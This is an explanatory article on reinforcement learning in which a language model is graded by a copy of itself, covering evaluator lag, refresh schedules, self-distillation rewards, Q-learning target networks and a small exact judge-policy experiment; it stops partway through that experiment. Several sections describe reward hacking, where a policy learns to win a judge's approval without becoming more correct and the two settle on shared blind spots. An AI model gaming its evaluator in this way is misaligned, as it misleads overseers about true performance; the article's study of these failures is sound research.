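# Evaluators copied from the model in training: lag, refresh and feedback

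## How a model comes to be scored by a copy of itself

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader gives each answer a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a reward model trained beforehand on human preferences, or a program that compares the answer with a known solution. Some methods instead take all or part of the reward from a copy of the model being trained. Many of these methods also update the copy during training, so the reward changes along with the model.

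The model in training is called the policy, or the student in papers on distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. The evaluator is the model whose output becomes the training signal. A copy is attractive as an evaluator because it is cheap and always available. *Grad2Reward* (2026) grades answers with a copy of the starting model to avoid the expense of a stronger external judge. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, add that a stronger teacher often does not exist when the aim is to surpass current models.

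The training loop has four steps:

1. The policy samples one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The evaluator processes the answers and produces a reward.
3. The optimiser takes one or more gradient steps on the policy's weights.
4. On some schedule, the evaluator takes new weights from the policy, and the loop starts again.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not have the fourth step, which updates the evaluator from the policy. The evaluator lag is how far the evaluator is behind the policy at any moment. It depends on how often the update happens and how much of the policy it carries over.

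### Three kinds of evaluator output

An evaluator can act as a judge. Its prompt contains the question, the policy's answer and a request for a grade, and the grade it writes becomes the reward. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, includes a variant in which the policy model replaces GPT-5.4 as the judge.

The evaluator can also supply a majority-vote label. It answers the same question many times, its most common final answer becomes the label, and the policy earns a reward when its own answer matches. This method needs no grading prompt, but it rewards a wrong answer if that answer is the most common one.

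The evaluator can also act as a teacher that supplies probabilities for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The teacher processes the policy's finished answer without generating any text and computes, at each position, the probability it would have given each possible next token. This produces at least one number per token, rather than the single number a judge or a vote gives for a whole answer, so the signal also indicates where in the answer something went wrong.

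### Why anyone refreshes the evaluator

The simplest arrangement is never to refresh the judge. *Grad2Reward* freezes its judge for the whole run so that the feedback stays consistent. The drawback appears as the policy changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other physical systems, describes the general problem that an evaluator trained on earlier behaviour may misjudge the situations a better policy reaches.

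Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, measured a case of this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They ran a frozen teacher, which had the verified solution in its prompt, over a fixed set of incorrect answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Where those answers ended, the teacher gave stopping an average probability of 94.5%. Where they contained a word such as "Wait", which usually opens a correction, it gave that word only 22.0%. As training went on, the policy became much more likely to produce such words. The measurement shows that the teacher and the policy had diverged, but not which was the better guide, because a fresh copy of the policy would have agreed with the policy more closely whatever the policy had learned.

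Accuracy is more direct evidence. Hübotter and colleagues found that late in training the policy answered more questions correctly than the starting teacher, even though the teacher had extra information in its prompt. By then a frozen evaluator would have been the weaker model, although in the same experiments a frozen teacher still trained the policy well.

An evaluator refreshed from the policy brings in only what the policy has learned. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes VeriFine, a driving-reasoning system in which an agent rewrites the judge's grading criteria when the policy stops improving, and human experts settle the disagreements. With the revised criteria, the judge's correlation with human raters rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the policy scored 83.13 for reasoning instead of 68.05 on an equal training budget. The new information in VeriFine came from people.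 A bare copy of the policy contains no anchor, which is information in the loop that the policy cannot change, such as a correct answer, a program's output or a human label.

Refreshing the evaluator also creates a moving target. The optimiser computes each gradient step as though the reward were a fixed function of the answer, but after a refresh the same answer can receive a different reward. If the policy has picked up a bad habit, the next evaluator may share it and reward it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this evaluator–policy co-adaptation and warns that the two can settle on shared blind spots. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks when grading criteria and policy change together. Neither survey gives the refresh rate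 at which the danger begins. Moving targets were a problem before language models, as in the game-playing deep Q-network, which took its training targets from a periodically copied network.

### How token probabilities act as a reward

A judge's grade is clearly a reward. A teacher's token probabilities are a reward too, but proving it takes a short derivation, which also shows what a refresh does to them.

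Fix one position in an answer. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at that position, and $q(v)$ the probability that the evaluator gives to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here each disagreement is weighted by the policy's probabilities, $p$, which makes it the reverse KL. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives the forward KL, which uses the evaluator's probabilities as weights instead. The choice affects which tokens' scores change in training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives that the reverse-KL gradient on a token's raw score contains the factor $p(v)$, so the score of a token that the policy almost never produces hardly changes, however strongly the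 evaluator favours it. The forward-KL gradient is $p(v)-q(v)$, which does not contain that factor.

Now differentiate the reverse KL with respect to the policy's weights $\theta$, holding the evaluator constant. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) sets out the steps. The product rule gives two sums:

$$\nabla_\theta D=\sum_v \nabla_\theta p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}+\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(v)$$

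The sum on the right equals the gradient of $\sum_v p(v)$. Probabilities always add up to one, so that gradient is zero. In the remaining sum, replacing $\nabla_\theta p(v)$ by $p(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(v)$ turns it into an average over tokens drawn from the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta D=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\;\nabla_\theta\log p(v)\right]$$

Policy-gradient methods, the standard family of reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, raise expected reward $r$ by moving the weights along the average of $r\,\nabla_\theta\log p(v)$. Lowering the divergence is therefore the same operation as raising a reward of

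$$r(v)=\log q(v)-\log p(v)$$

at each token. If the policy gave a token probability 0.5 and the evaluator gives it 0.9, the reward is about +0.59 (in natural logarithms). If the evaluator gives it 0.1, the reward is about −1.61.

This takes very little code. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a method that samples answers from the policy, computes the teacher's log-probabilities for the sampled tokens, subtracts the policy's own log-probabilities, and passes the result to an existing reinforcement-learning program as the reward. Each sampled token gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes two versions that need more computation, one that sums over the whole vocabulary and another that sums over the tokens to which the policy gives the highest probability.

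The derivation treats the text before each token as given. Each token also affects all the text after it, but the usual implementations ignore this. For example, *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) detaches the generated text from the gradient computation so that each position is treated separately. Thinking Machines considers it more correct to count later tokens as well, but found no gain from doing so.

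The identity holds exactly only for reverse KL. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *OPD+* that when a program computes another divergence at the sampled token and treats its negative as a fixed reward, the sum that vanished above generally does not vanish, and the gradient is wrong. For forward KL, the correct weight on a token is $u=q(v)/p(v)$, the evaluator's probability for the token divided by the policy's, but the fixed-reward method gives $-u\ln u$. If the evaluator finds a token twice as probable as the policy does, the correct weight is +2 and the method gives about −1.39, so training lowers the token's probability when it should raise it.

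The paper's experiments on Qwen3 models agree with the algebra. On a tool-use task, the starting model scored 24.63%. Using forward KL as a fixed reward drove the score to zero, while the corrected weight raised it to 59.01% at the best checkpoint. For reverse KL, theory predicts that the correction makes no difference on average. It made almost none on three mathematics contests (48.96% against 48.99%), although the tool-use score rose from 59.97% to 61.44%. The bias comes from holding the reward constant. A program that sums a divergence over the whole vocabulary and differentiates the sum avoids this bias, which is why several self-distillation methods can safely use forward KL or the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. The per-token reward is still a good way to think about those methods, but it doesn't describe them exactly.

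### Why the teacher needs to see something extra

Immediately after a refresh, the evaluator and the policy have the same weights. If their prompts are also the same, $q$ equals $p$ in the reward formula, so every token gets a reward of zero and the evaluator provides no training signal.

Self on-policy distillation avoids this problem by giving the evaluator more information than the policy has: a correct solution, an error message, or another answer to the same question that succeeded. Hübotter and colleagues illustrate it with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers up to *n*. The policy writes a range that includes *n*, and the feedback is that *n* should not be included. The same model then scores the original answer with that feedback in its prompt. Its probabilities drop at the tokens that put *n* in the range and barely change elsewhere, so those tokens receive most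 of the negative reward. The training program blocks gradients through the evaluator because the optimiser could otherwise shrink the divergence by making the evaluator ignore the feedback.

Once the policy has moved away from the copy, the reward has two sources. Let $f$ be the extra information. Then

$$\log q(v\mid f)-\log p(v)=\big[\log q(v\mid f)-\log q(v)\big]+\big[\log q(v)-\log p(v)\big]$$

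The left bracket is the effect of the extra information, measured with the evaluator's weights. The right bracket compares the evaluator's older weights with the policy's current ones on the same prompt, and it penalises tokens that have become more probable since the copy. It therefore opposes recent changes in the policy, good or bad. A refresh resets the right bracket to zero, and it builds up again as the policy changes. If the evaluator always has the policy's latest weights, the right bracket stays at zero and only the effect of the extra information remains.

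Judges and majority votes behave differently at a refresh. A judge with the same weights as the policy can still grade one answer high and another low, so the reward does not disappear. However, the refresh changes the standard the judge grades by.

### Four update rules and their lag

Write $\theta_t$ for the policy's weights after gradient step $t$ and $\phi_t$ for the evaluator's. Four rules cover nearly all the methods in use.

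| Rule | Evaluator's weights | Lag in gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator | $\phi_t=\theta_0$ | $t$, growing throughout the run |
| Hard refresh every $M$ steps | $\phi_t=\theta_t$ if $M$ divides $t$, otherwise $\phi_t=\phi_{t-1}$ | cycles from 0 to $M-1$; mean $(M-1)/2$ |
| Moving average with mixing rate $a$ | $\phi_t=(1-a)\,\phi_{t-1}+a\,\theta_t$ | mean $(1-a)/a$ once the run is long enough |
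| Current-policy evaluator | $\phi_t=\theta_t$ | 0 |

The frozen and current-policy rules are extreme cases of both the hard refresh and the moving average. A hard refresh with $M=1$ or a moving average with $a=1$ gives a current-policy evaluator. A refresh interval longer than the run or a mixing rate of zero leaves the evaluator frozen.

*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean lag of hard refreshes and of moving averages to compare the two fairly. With a hard refresh every $M$ steps, the lag rises by one each step, from 0 after a copy to $M-1$ on the step before the next. Each value occurs equally often, so the mean is $(M-1)/2$, or 24.5 steps for $M=50$. A moving average with mixing rate $a$ contains a little of every past policy. The weights from $k$ steps ago have a share of $a(1-a)^k$, so the mean lag is $(1-a)/a$, or 24 steps for $a=0.04$. Setting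 the two means equal gives $a=2/(M+1)$, which Guo and colleagues used to match a moving average to the fifty-step refresh in their experiment.

Hard refresh and a moving average can have the same mean lag but update the evaluator differently. Under hard refresh, the lag climbs to 49 steps, then drops to zero when the policy is copied again. The evaluator does not change between copies. Guo and colleagues call this stretch an isolation period, because nothing the policy does during it can affect the evaluator. A moving average has a constant mean lag and no isolation period. At a rate of 0.04, it gives the latest policy a weight of 4% at every step, even when the policy has just got worse. Policies at least 50 steps old still make up about 13% of the average, whereas the hard copy is never more than 49 steps old.

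The moving-average formula applies to a run that has lasted many times the mean lag. Early in training, the starting weights still dominate the average. Hübotter and colleagues use a mixing rate of 0.01, for which the formula gives a mean lag of 99 steps, but they compare their teachers over only the first 90 steps. If the average is updated once per step, about 40% of the evaluator at step 90 is still the starting model. A slow moving average in a short run is therefore close to a frozen evaluator.

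Lag in steps is also only a proxy for how different the two models are. Five steps at a high learning rate may change more outputs than fifty at a low one. A direct measure compares the two models' outputs on the same prompts, for example by KL divergence.

### Traces that a changing evaluator can leave

A hard refresh can show up in the training record as an abrupt change in the reward, or in the divergence between evaluator and policy, on the step of the copy, even though the policy's answers have hardly changed. Guo and colleagues call the size of the change in the evaluator's weights the refresh shock. Between copies, staleness can build up as the policy produces answers that the older evaluator scores badly or inconsistently. Staleness should worsen with the number of steps since the last copy and ease after the next one.

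Evaluator drift is a change in what the evaluator rewards that doesn't make it more accurate. Refreshing is meant to make the evaluator better at telling right from wrong, so that kind of change isn't drift. Drift builds up gradually and continues across refreshes, because each new evaluator inherits some of the policy's errors and rewards them, which helps pass more of them on to the next evaluator. An evaluator updated as a moving average of the policy can drift without any sudden change. Collapse is a steep loss of true performance during training, often while the measured reward stays high.

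The reward curve alone cannot reveal the last two, because it is plotted from the faulty evaluator's own scores. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used Gemma-3-12B-it as both policy and judge on school mathematics problems and checked the results against the known answers. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge passed rose by 0.16 to 0.21, while the share of correct answers did not change significantly. Without the answer key, those three runs would have looked like successes. A gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of correct answers is a warning sign, but it does not identify the cause, because a policy can also learn to exploit an evaluator that never changes.

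An experimenter can separate a change in the evaluator from a change in the policy by holding the answers fixed and varying only the evaluator. *DRACO* compares judges this way. It sends the grading requests from a finished run, word for word, to earlier checkpoints of the policy, because comparing two separately trained runs would mix differences between the judges with differences between the policies they had shaped. Replaying the same requests across successive evaluators would expose drift, provided there is an anchor for determining which changed grades are improvements.

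### Two neighbouring effects

Evaluator lag is different from rollout staleness, though the two are easy to confuse. A rollout is a sampled answer, and it becomes stale when the policy is updated after sampling it. This happens whenever training takes several gradient steps on one large batch, as the main baseline in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments does, with four steps. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability when it was sampled. Guo and colleagues cap this ratio at 2. The correction adjusts for training on answers from an older policy. It does not update the evaluator, and even fresh answers can be scored by an evaluator that is fifty steps old.

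The other neighbour is the reference model of a KL penalty. Many reinforcement-learning programs maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an older model from which the policy should not stray too far; $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. Some programs reset $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the current policy from time to time. A reset moves the centre of the region in which the policy can cheaply roam, but $r$ gives every answer the same reward as before.

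When the score comes from token probabilities, an evaluator differs little from a reference model. Thinking Machines implements distillation by changing one line, which replaces the reference model with the teacher. LMSYS (2026), whose training framework offers the same option, sets the task reward to zero in its pure-distillation mode, so the divergence from the teacher drives the whole update. When the teacher is a copy of the policy, the extra information in its prompt makes it an evaluator. Without that information, the left bracket in the decomposition above is zero and only the pull towards older weights is left, which is exactly a KL penalty.

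## Periodic copying in Q-learning and when it stabilises learning

In Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, a program learns how much future reward each available action will bring. Since 2015, neural-network versions have taken their training targets from a lagging copy of the network being trained. Several theorems establish when such a copy makes learning converge and when it cannot.

### How Q-learning learns from its own estimates

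An agent in state $x$ takes action $u$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $x'$. The estimate $Q(x,u)$ is the total reward that the agent expects from then on. Each later reward counts for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The correct values $Q^*$ satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(x,u)=r(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u'}Q^*(x',u')\Big]$$

The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning turns this equation into an update. After each move it computes a target, $r+\gamma\max_{u'}Q(x',u')$, and shifts $Q(x,u)$ part of the way towards it. The reward comes from the environment, but the rest of the target is the program's own estimate, an approach researchers call bootstrapping.

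If the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state and action, an update changes only one entry. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so raising the estimate for one state usually also changes the estimate for the next state, which moves the target.

An example with a single weight $w$ shows the problem. Suppose the program values state A at $w$ and state B at $2w$, and trains only on the move from A to B, which gives no reward. With $\gamma=0.6$, the target for A is $0.6\times 2w=1.2w$. Starting from $w=1$, a step one tenth of the way to the target raises $w$ to 1.02, but it also raises the target from 1.2 to 1.224, so the gap widens from 0.2 to 0.204. With repeated steps, $w$ grows forever, although the correct value of both states is zero.

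This example has all three parts of the "deadly triad": bootstrapping, estimates that share weights, and training data that do not match the behaviour under evaluation. The data do not match because the program never trains on what happens after B.

The deep Q-network (DQN; Mnih and colleagues, 2015) used a second network, called the target network, to keep the learning target fixed between refreshes. The target network supplied the $\max_{u'}Q(x',u')$ term, and its weights were replaced with the learner's at regular intervals, which is called a hard refresh. Li, Xu and Yu (2022), in *A Note on Target Q-learning For Solving Finite MDPs*, recall that the DQN team attributed much of the system's performance to the target network, based on their own tests. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a 2016 method for continuous control, replaced the periodic copy with a moving average of the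 learner's weights, which reinforcement-learning papers call a soft update. Kobayashi and Ilboudo wrote in *t-Soft Update of Target Network for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that soft updates had become the mainstream choice in software libraries.

### A one-number model of lag

The two-state example extends to a small model, made up here as an illustration. The learner is one number, $w$, whose correct value is zero, and $c$ is its frozen copy. The target is $b$ times the copy. Each gradient step moves the learner a fraction $s$ of the way there:

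$$w\leftarrow(1-s)\,w+s\,b\,c$$

Just after a refresh, $w=c$. After $M$ steps, when the next refresh is due, the learner has reached

$$w=\Big[(1-s)^M+\big(1-(1-s)^M\big)\,b\Big]\,c$$

The bracket is the factor by which one refresh cycle multiplies the error. Learning converges if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For step sizes between 0 and 2, $(1-s)^M$ approaches zero as the interval grows, so the factor approaches $b$. Thus $b$ is the factor by which a complete fit to the frozen copy multiplies the error.

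| $b$ | $s$ | Factor at $M=1$ | Factor at a longer interval | Limit for very long intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.2 | −1.28, diverges | −0.824 at $M=2$, converges | −0.9, converges |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.02, diverges | 1.13 at $M=10$, diverges | 1.2, diverges |
| −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.75, converges | −1.20 at $M=20$, diverges | −1.5, diverges |

With $b=-0.9$, the step size is too large and the learner overshoots its target. If the copy refreshes after that step, the overshoot becomes part of the next target. A second step towards the same target removes most of the overshoot before the copy refreshes, so refreshing every two steps is enough for convergence.

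In the two-state example, where $b=1.2$, the error grows by 2% a step at $M=1$. It grows by 13% per cycle at $M=10$, or about 1.2% a step, and by about 0.2% a step at $M=100$. Copying less often slows the divergence, but no interval stops it, because even a complete fit to the copy's targets enlarges the error.

With $b=-1.5$, too much lag makes learning diverge. Frequent refreshes move the target towards zero as the learner approaches zero. At $M=5$ the factor is only −0.02, so one cycle removes nearly all the error. From $M=16$ onwards, the learner follows an outdated target so far past zero that each cycle ends further from zero than it began.

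A moving average can behave differently from a hard refresh with the same mean lag. In the last case, a mixing rate of 2/21 gives a mean lag of 9.5 steps, the same as $M=20$, yet the error shrinks by about 10% a step in the long run. This is because the averaged copy takes in only a little of each overshoot, while the hard refresh takes in all of it. Averaging does not help with $b=1.2$ at any mixing rate.

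In this model, a smaller step size would stabilise every case that lag stabilises. With $b=-0.9$, for example, a step size of 0.5 multiplies the error by 0.05 at each step without any lag. This can fail when the model has two numbers. Suppose their copies are $c_1$ and $c_2$, and their targets are $1.5c_1+1.5c_2$ and $-c_1-c_2$. At every step, the first number moves all the way to its target and the second moves a tenth of the way. Without lag, the error grows by about 16% a step in the long run. Scaling both step sizes down together never stops the growth, but refreshing the copies at any interval of four steps or more does.

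The two numbers learn at different speeds. Fitting both completely would reduce the error, but the first number amplifies its own error before the second has caught up. A frozen copy gives the second number time to catch up.

### Tables: copying is safe but brings no clear gain

When each state-action pair has its own table entry, discounting rules out the bad values of $b$. If the entries of two tables differ by at most $d$, the targets computed from them differ by at most $\gamma d$. The rewards are the same in both, neither the maximum over actions nor the average over next states can enlarge the difference, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$. Computing the targets is therefore a contraction, meaning that it shrinks all differences by at least a fixed factor, and repeating it leads to a single solution, $Q^*$.

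Lee and He (2020), in *Periodic Q-Learning*, used this property to analyse hard refreshes. They assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and independent samples from a fixed distribution that gives every state–action pair a positive probability. After $N$ refreshes,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q_N-Q^*\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty$$

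where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any entry and $\varepsilon$ bounds the expected squared error of the fit to each frozen set of targets. With $\gamma=0.9$, fifty refreshes leave about 0.5% of the initial error, and imperfect fitting adds at most $10\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. An interval that is too short to fit the targets well makes $\varepsilon$ larger.

Lee and He also concluded that periodic copying needs far fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning, but they compared it with a 2003 bound for the ordinary method, and later bounds are much lower. Li and colleagues also found an error in the analysis of the copying method. The corrected bound on the number of samples grows with the fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than the fourth, which makes it roughly a hundred times larger at $\gamma=0.99$. They then tightened the analysis for a version that updates all state-action pairs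 in turn, with $\gamma$ above one half, and obtained a bound of the same order as the best one they cite for ordinary Q-learning. So when the Q-values are stored in a table, periodic copying does not need a higher order of samples, but it has not been proven to need fewer.

Long intervals can still slow learning down. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives a worst-case error factor per cycle of $\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-s)^M$ for a table without sampling noise, which is the one-number model with $b=\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $s=0.1$, the error shrinks by 1% a step at $M=1$, by 0.67% at $M=10$ and by 0.21% at $M=50$. Longer cycles each remove more error, but not enough to make up for the extra steps.

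### Shared weights: when a finite interval is enough

The two-state example shows that discounting alone does not guarantee stable learning when weights are shared. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) studied this case in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. They focused on policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of a fixed way of acting without trying to improve it. The standard bootstrapping method for this is temporal-difference learning.

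Fellows and colleagues treat the frozen copy as the thing that learns. In each cycle, the learner takes $M$ gradient steps towards the frozen targets and then replaces the copy with the result, so each cycle is one update of the copy. At $M=1$ this is ordinary temporal-difference learning. As $M$ grows, it approaches fully fitted policy evaluation, in which the learner fits each set of targets completely before the next refresh. They call the cases in between partially fitted.

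Their main theorem says that if the fully fitted version is stable near a solution, a long enough finite interval makes the partially fitted version stable too, even where ordinary learning diverges. Let $F$ bound the factor by which one complete fit can multiply the error, and let $P$ be the same bound for one ordinary step. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest curvature of the fitting problem, which sets how fast the slowest direction learns. Any interval satisfying

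$$M>1+\frac{\ln(1-F)-\ln(P+F)}{\ln(1-s\lambda)}$$

is long enough. The theorem needs $F$ below 1, positive and bounded curvature, and a constant step size that is small enough for the curvature. The convergence result built on it also assumes independent samples with limited noise and a learner that stays in the region where the bounds hold.

Fellows and colleagues illustrate their bound with $F=0.85$, $P=1.5$ and $s=0.1$, which give an interval of 28 steps when $\lambda=1$ and 275 steps when $\lambda=0.1$. The slowest direction determines the interval, as in the two-number example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a shorter interval may also work.

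With a constant step size and noisy samples, the error shrinks geometrically only until the estimate reaches a ball around the solution. A smaller step size makes the ball smaller. But if the step size decays to zero during training, the target network no longer helps, and learning is stable only where ordinary temporal-difference learning is stable. In the one-number model, this happens because $(1-s)^M$ is close to $1-Ms$ for very small $s$, so $M$ steps towards a frozen target amount to one ordinary step of size $Ms$.

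The paper tests the prediction on Baird's counterexample, a small problem known for making temporal-difference learning diverge. All rewards are zero, and the model can represent the correct values exactly. The training data cover all states equally, while the policy under evaluation goes to one state and stays there. With a step size of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, learning diverged at $M=1$, diverged more slowly at intervals of 5 and 10, and converged at intervals of 500 or more. Testing only the short intervals might therefore have suggested that lag can delay divergence but not prevent it.

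### When the preferred action keeps changing

Q-learning is harder to analyse than policy evaluation because the maximum in its target can switch between actions as the estimates change. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) proved convergence for periodic and averaged targets, but only for policy evaluation. Lee extends the theory to Q-learning with linear function approximation, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features.

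Each choice of preferred actions gives a different matrix by which one cycle multiplies the error. For a hard refresh, the matrix is

$$A_M=B+(I-sG)^M(I-B)$$

where $B$ is the effect of a complete fit and $G$ records how strongly the features vary and overlap in the training data. This is the one-number formula with matrices in place of numbers.

Two matrices that each shrink errors when applied repeatedly can still enlarge an error when they alternate. Lee therefore uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of the matrices can produce. If it is below 1, the error goes to zero however the preferred actions switch. For the learner to converge while the target is fixed, the step size must lie between 0 and 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $G$.

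Under that condition, the behaviour at long intervals depends on the joint spectral radius of the complete fit. If it is below 1, learning converges at every sufficiently long interval, even if ordinary Q-learning fails the test. If it is above 1, every sufficiently long interval fails the test, even if ordinary Q-learning passes. The case $b=-1.5$ above is a one-number example of this failure. Intervals in the middle need their own check, since they can fail when both extremes pass, or the reverse. A failed test also doesn't prove that a run will diverge, because the worst sequence of actions may never occur.

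For moving averages, Lee proves that if the complete fit passes the test, learning converges for every sufficiently small positive mixing rate. If ordinary Q-learning passes the test, learning also converges for mixing rates close to 1, provided the average uses the learner's weights from after each step. If it uses the weights from before the step, the copy stays one step behind even at a rate of 1, and the guarantee no longer follows.

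Lee's main results are for updates without sampling noise, where the error vanishes. Noisy training needs further standard assumptions. The theorems show that suitable intervals and mixing rates exist but don't give usable values for a large neural network, so practitioners still choose them by experiment.

### Hard and soft updates in simulated robots

Kobayashi and Ilboudo compared update rules in experiments. They worried that a soft update copies every change in the learner at the same rate, including sudden changes in a wrong direction. Their alternative, the t-soft update, is named after Student's t-distribution, a bell curve whose heavy tails make outliers less influential.

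For each layer of the network, the t-soft update compares the average squared difference between the learner's weights and the copy's with its usual size. The larger the difference relative to its usual size, the lower the mixing rate for that layer. With the settings in the main experiments and a typical recent history, the mixing rate is 1/2 when the squared difference is its usual size, 2/3 when there is no difference, and 1/6 when the squared difference is nine times its usual size.

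The experiments used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole, balancing a double pendulum, and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot run. Each method had ten runs per task. The hard refresh happened every three steps and the soft update had a mixing rate of 0.5, so both had a mean lag of one step. The two had performed about equally well on a simpler pole-balancing task.

On every task, learning often failed without a target network. The soft update failed in most runs on the double pendulum, where the hard refresh succeeded. On the four-legged robot, the soft update did better than the hard refresh, which lost performance late in training. Kobayashi and Ilboudo attribute this loss to overfitting. The t-soft update learned all four tasks, although it was not significantly better than the soft update on the two-legged robot. Ten runs per task is a small sample, but the reversal between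 tasks fits the theory that the better rule depends on the problem and that equal mean lag does not guarantee equal stability.

Kobayashi (2022), in *Consolidated Adaptive T-soft Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a copy filtered this way may stop following the learner if it keeps treating the learner's weights as outliers. His revised method takes the learner's weights that deviate most and pulls them back towards the copy. Both the original and revised methods treat a change according to its size, so neither can distinguish a large mistake from a large improvement.

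### What carries over to a judge's reward

None of these theorems covers a reward that comes from a judge, but a factor like $b$ matters there too. Suppose that a judge scores confident writing slightly too high. A policy trained against it will write more confidently, and at the next refresh that policy becomes the judge. If the new judge overrates confidence less than the old one, the error shrinks with each refresh. If it overrates confidence more, a longer refresh interval would slow the drift per gradient step but not stop it, as with $b=1.2$.

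Q-learning has some protection against the second outcome because part of every target is a reward from the environment, and discounting reduces the weight of the copied estimate. When the values are stored in a table, together these guarantee a contraction towards one correct solution. Training on a judge's score has no such guarantee, because the whole score may come from the copy and no discount factor shrinks its errors. There may also be many states in which the judge and policy agree with each other, including one where the judge passes everything and the policy writes anything.

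Long intervals between refreshes also have a different effect with a judge than in Q-learning. A Q-learner stops changing once its estimate matches the target, so more steps between refreshes mean a better fit. Training on a judge's score pushes the policy to maximise that score, so more steps against the same judge give it more time to find wrong answers that the judge accepts. Very long intervals, which make Q-learning safe when the complete fit is stable, could therefore be harmful with a judge. Self-distillation is closer to Q-learning in this respect, because the policy has set token probabilities to match, but like training on a judge's score, it lacks the discount factor.

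A Q-learner also needs to refresh its copy more than a language model does. The Q-learner's copy begins with poor estimates, and Kobayashi notes that a target network fixed at its initial weights can never produce correct targets. A language model can already grade many answers correctly before training starts, which is why a frozen teacher could still train the policy well in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments.

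Failure is also easier to see in Q-learning, because diverging estimates grow without limit and soon exceed any return possible in the task. A judge's scores are confined to a fixed scale, so a runaway feedback loop cannot be detected this way.

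## A judge and a policy small enough to measure exactly

An experimenter who knows the true quality of every possible output can measure a judge's errors directly. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) makes this possible by limiting outputs to sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, which gives $8^4=4{,}096$ possible outputs. A fixed function, $q^*$, assigns each one a true quality and is hidden from the judge.

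The policy and the judge are two separate gated recurrent units (GRUs), small neural networks that process a sequence one token at a time. The policy gives each sequence a probability, and the judge gives it a score. Sarr first trains the judge until its scores partly agree with $q^*$. Then the policy trains to earn higher scores, and the judge trains on the policy's outputs. In the baseline, the judge updates after every policy update. Because the networks are separate, changes in the policy affect the judge only through the judge's training data, not through copied weights.

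The work is a personal blog post that has not been peer reviewed. Sarr presents it as a diagnostic toy and does not claim that its numbers apply to language models.

### The four measurements

With so few outputs, a program can sum over all of them, which removes sampling error. Let $\pi(y)$ be the policy's probability for sequence $y$ and $J(y)$ the judge's score. Sarr tracks four quantities:

- True quality is the average of $q^*$ over the policy's outputs, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,q^*(y)$.
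- Judge alignment is the Spearman correlation between $J$ and $q^*$. It compares the judge's ranking of the sequences with the true ranking, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.
- Policy entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2\pi(y)$ in bits, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is 12 bits if all 4,096 sequences are equally likely and zero if the policy always writes the same one.
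- Perceived quality is the average score that the judge gives the policy's outputs, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,J(y)$.

Only perceived quality and entropy could be measured in a real training run without an answer key. Unlike the other three measures, alignment counts every sequence equally, including the thousands that the policy almost never writes.

### The baseline stalls while its score rises

Sarr ran the baseline with five random seeds. True quality rose sharply at the beginning. In most seeds it reached roughly the same level by the first iteration and barely changed afterwards, but one seed settled at a much lower level. Entropy fell almost immediately, and by iteration 3 the policy was nearly deterministic, which left it little chance of finding anything better. The judge's alignment also fell, most steeply at the start, while perceived quality kept rising until the end of the run.

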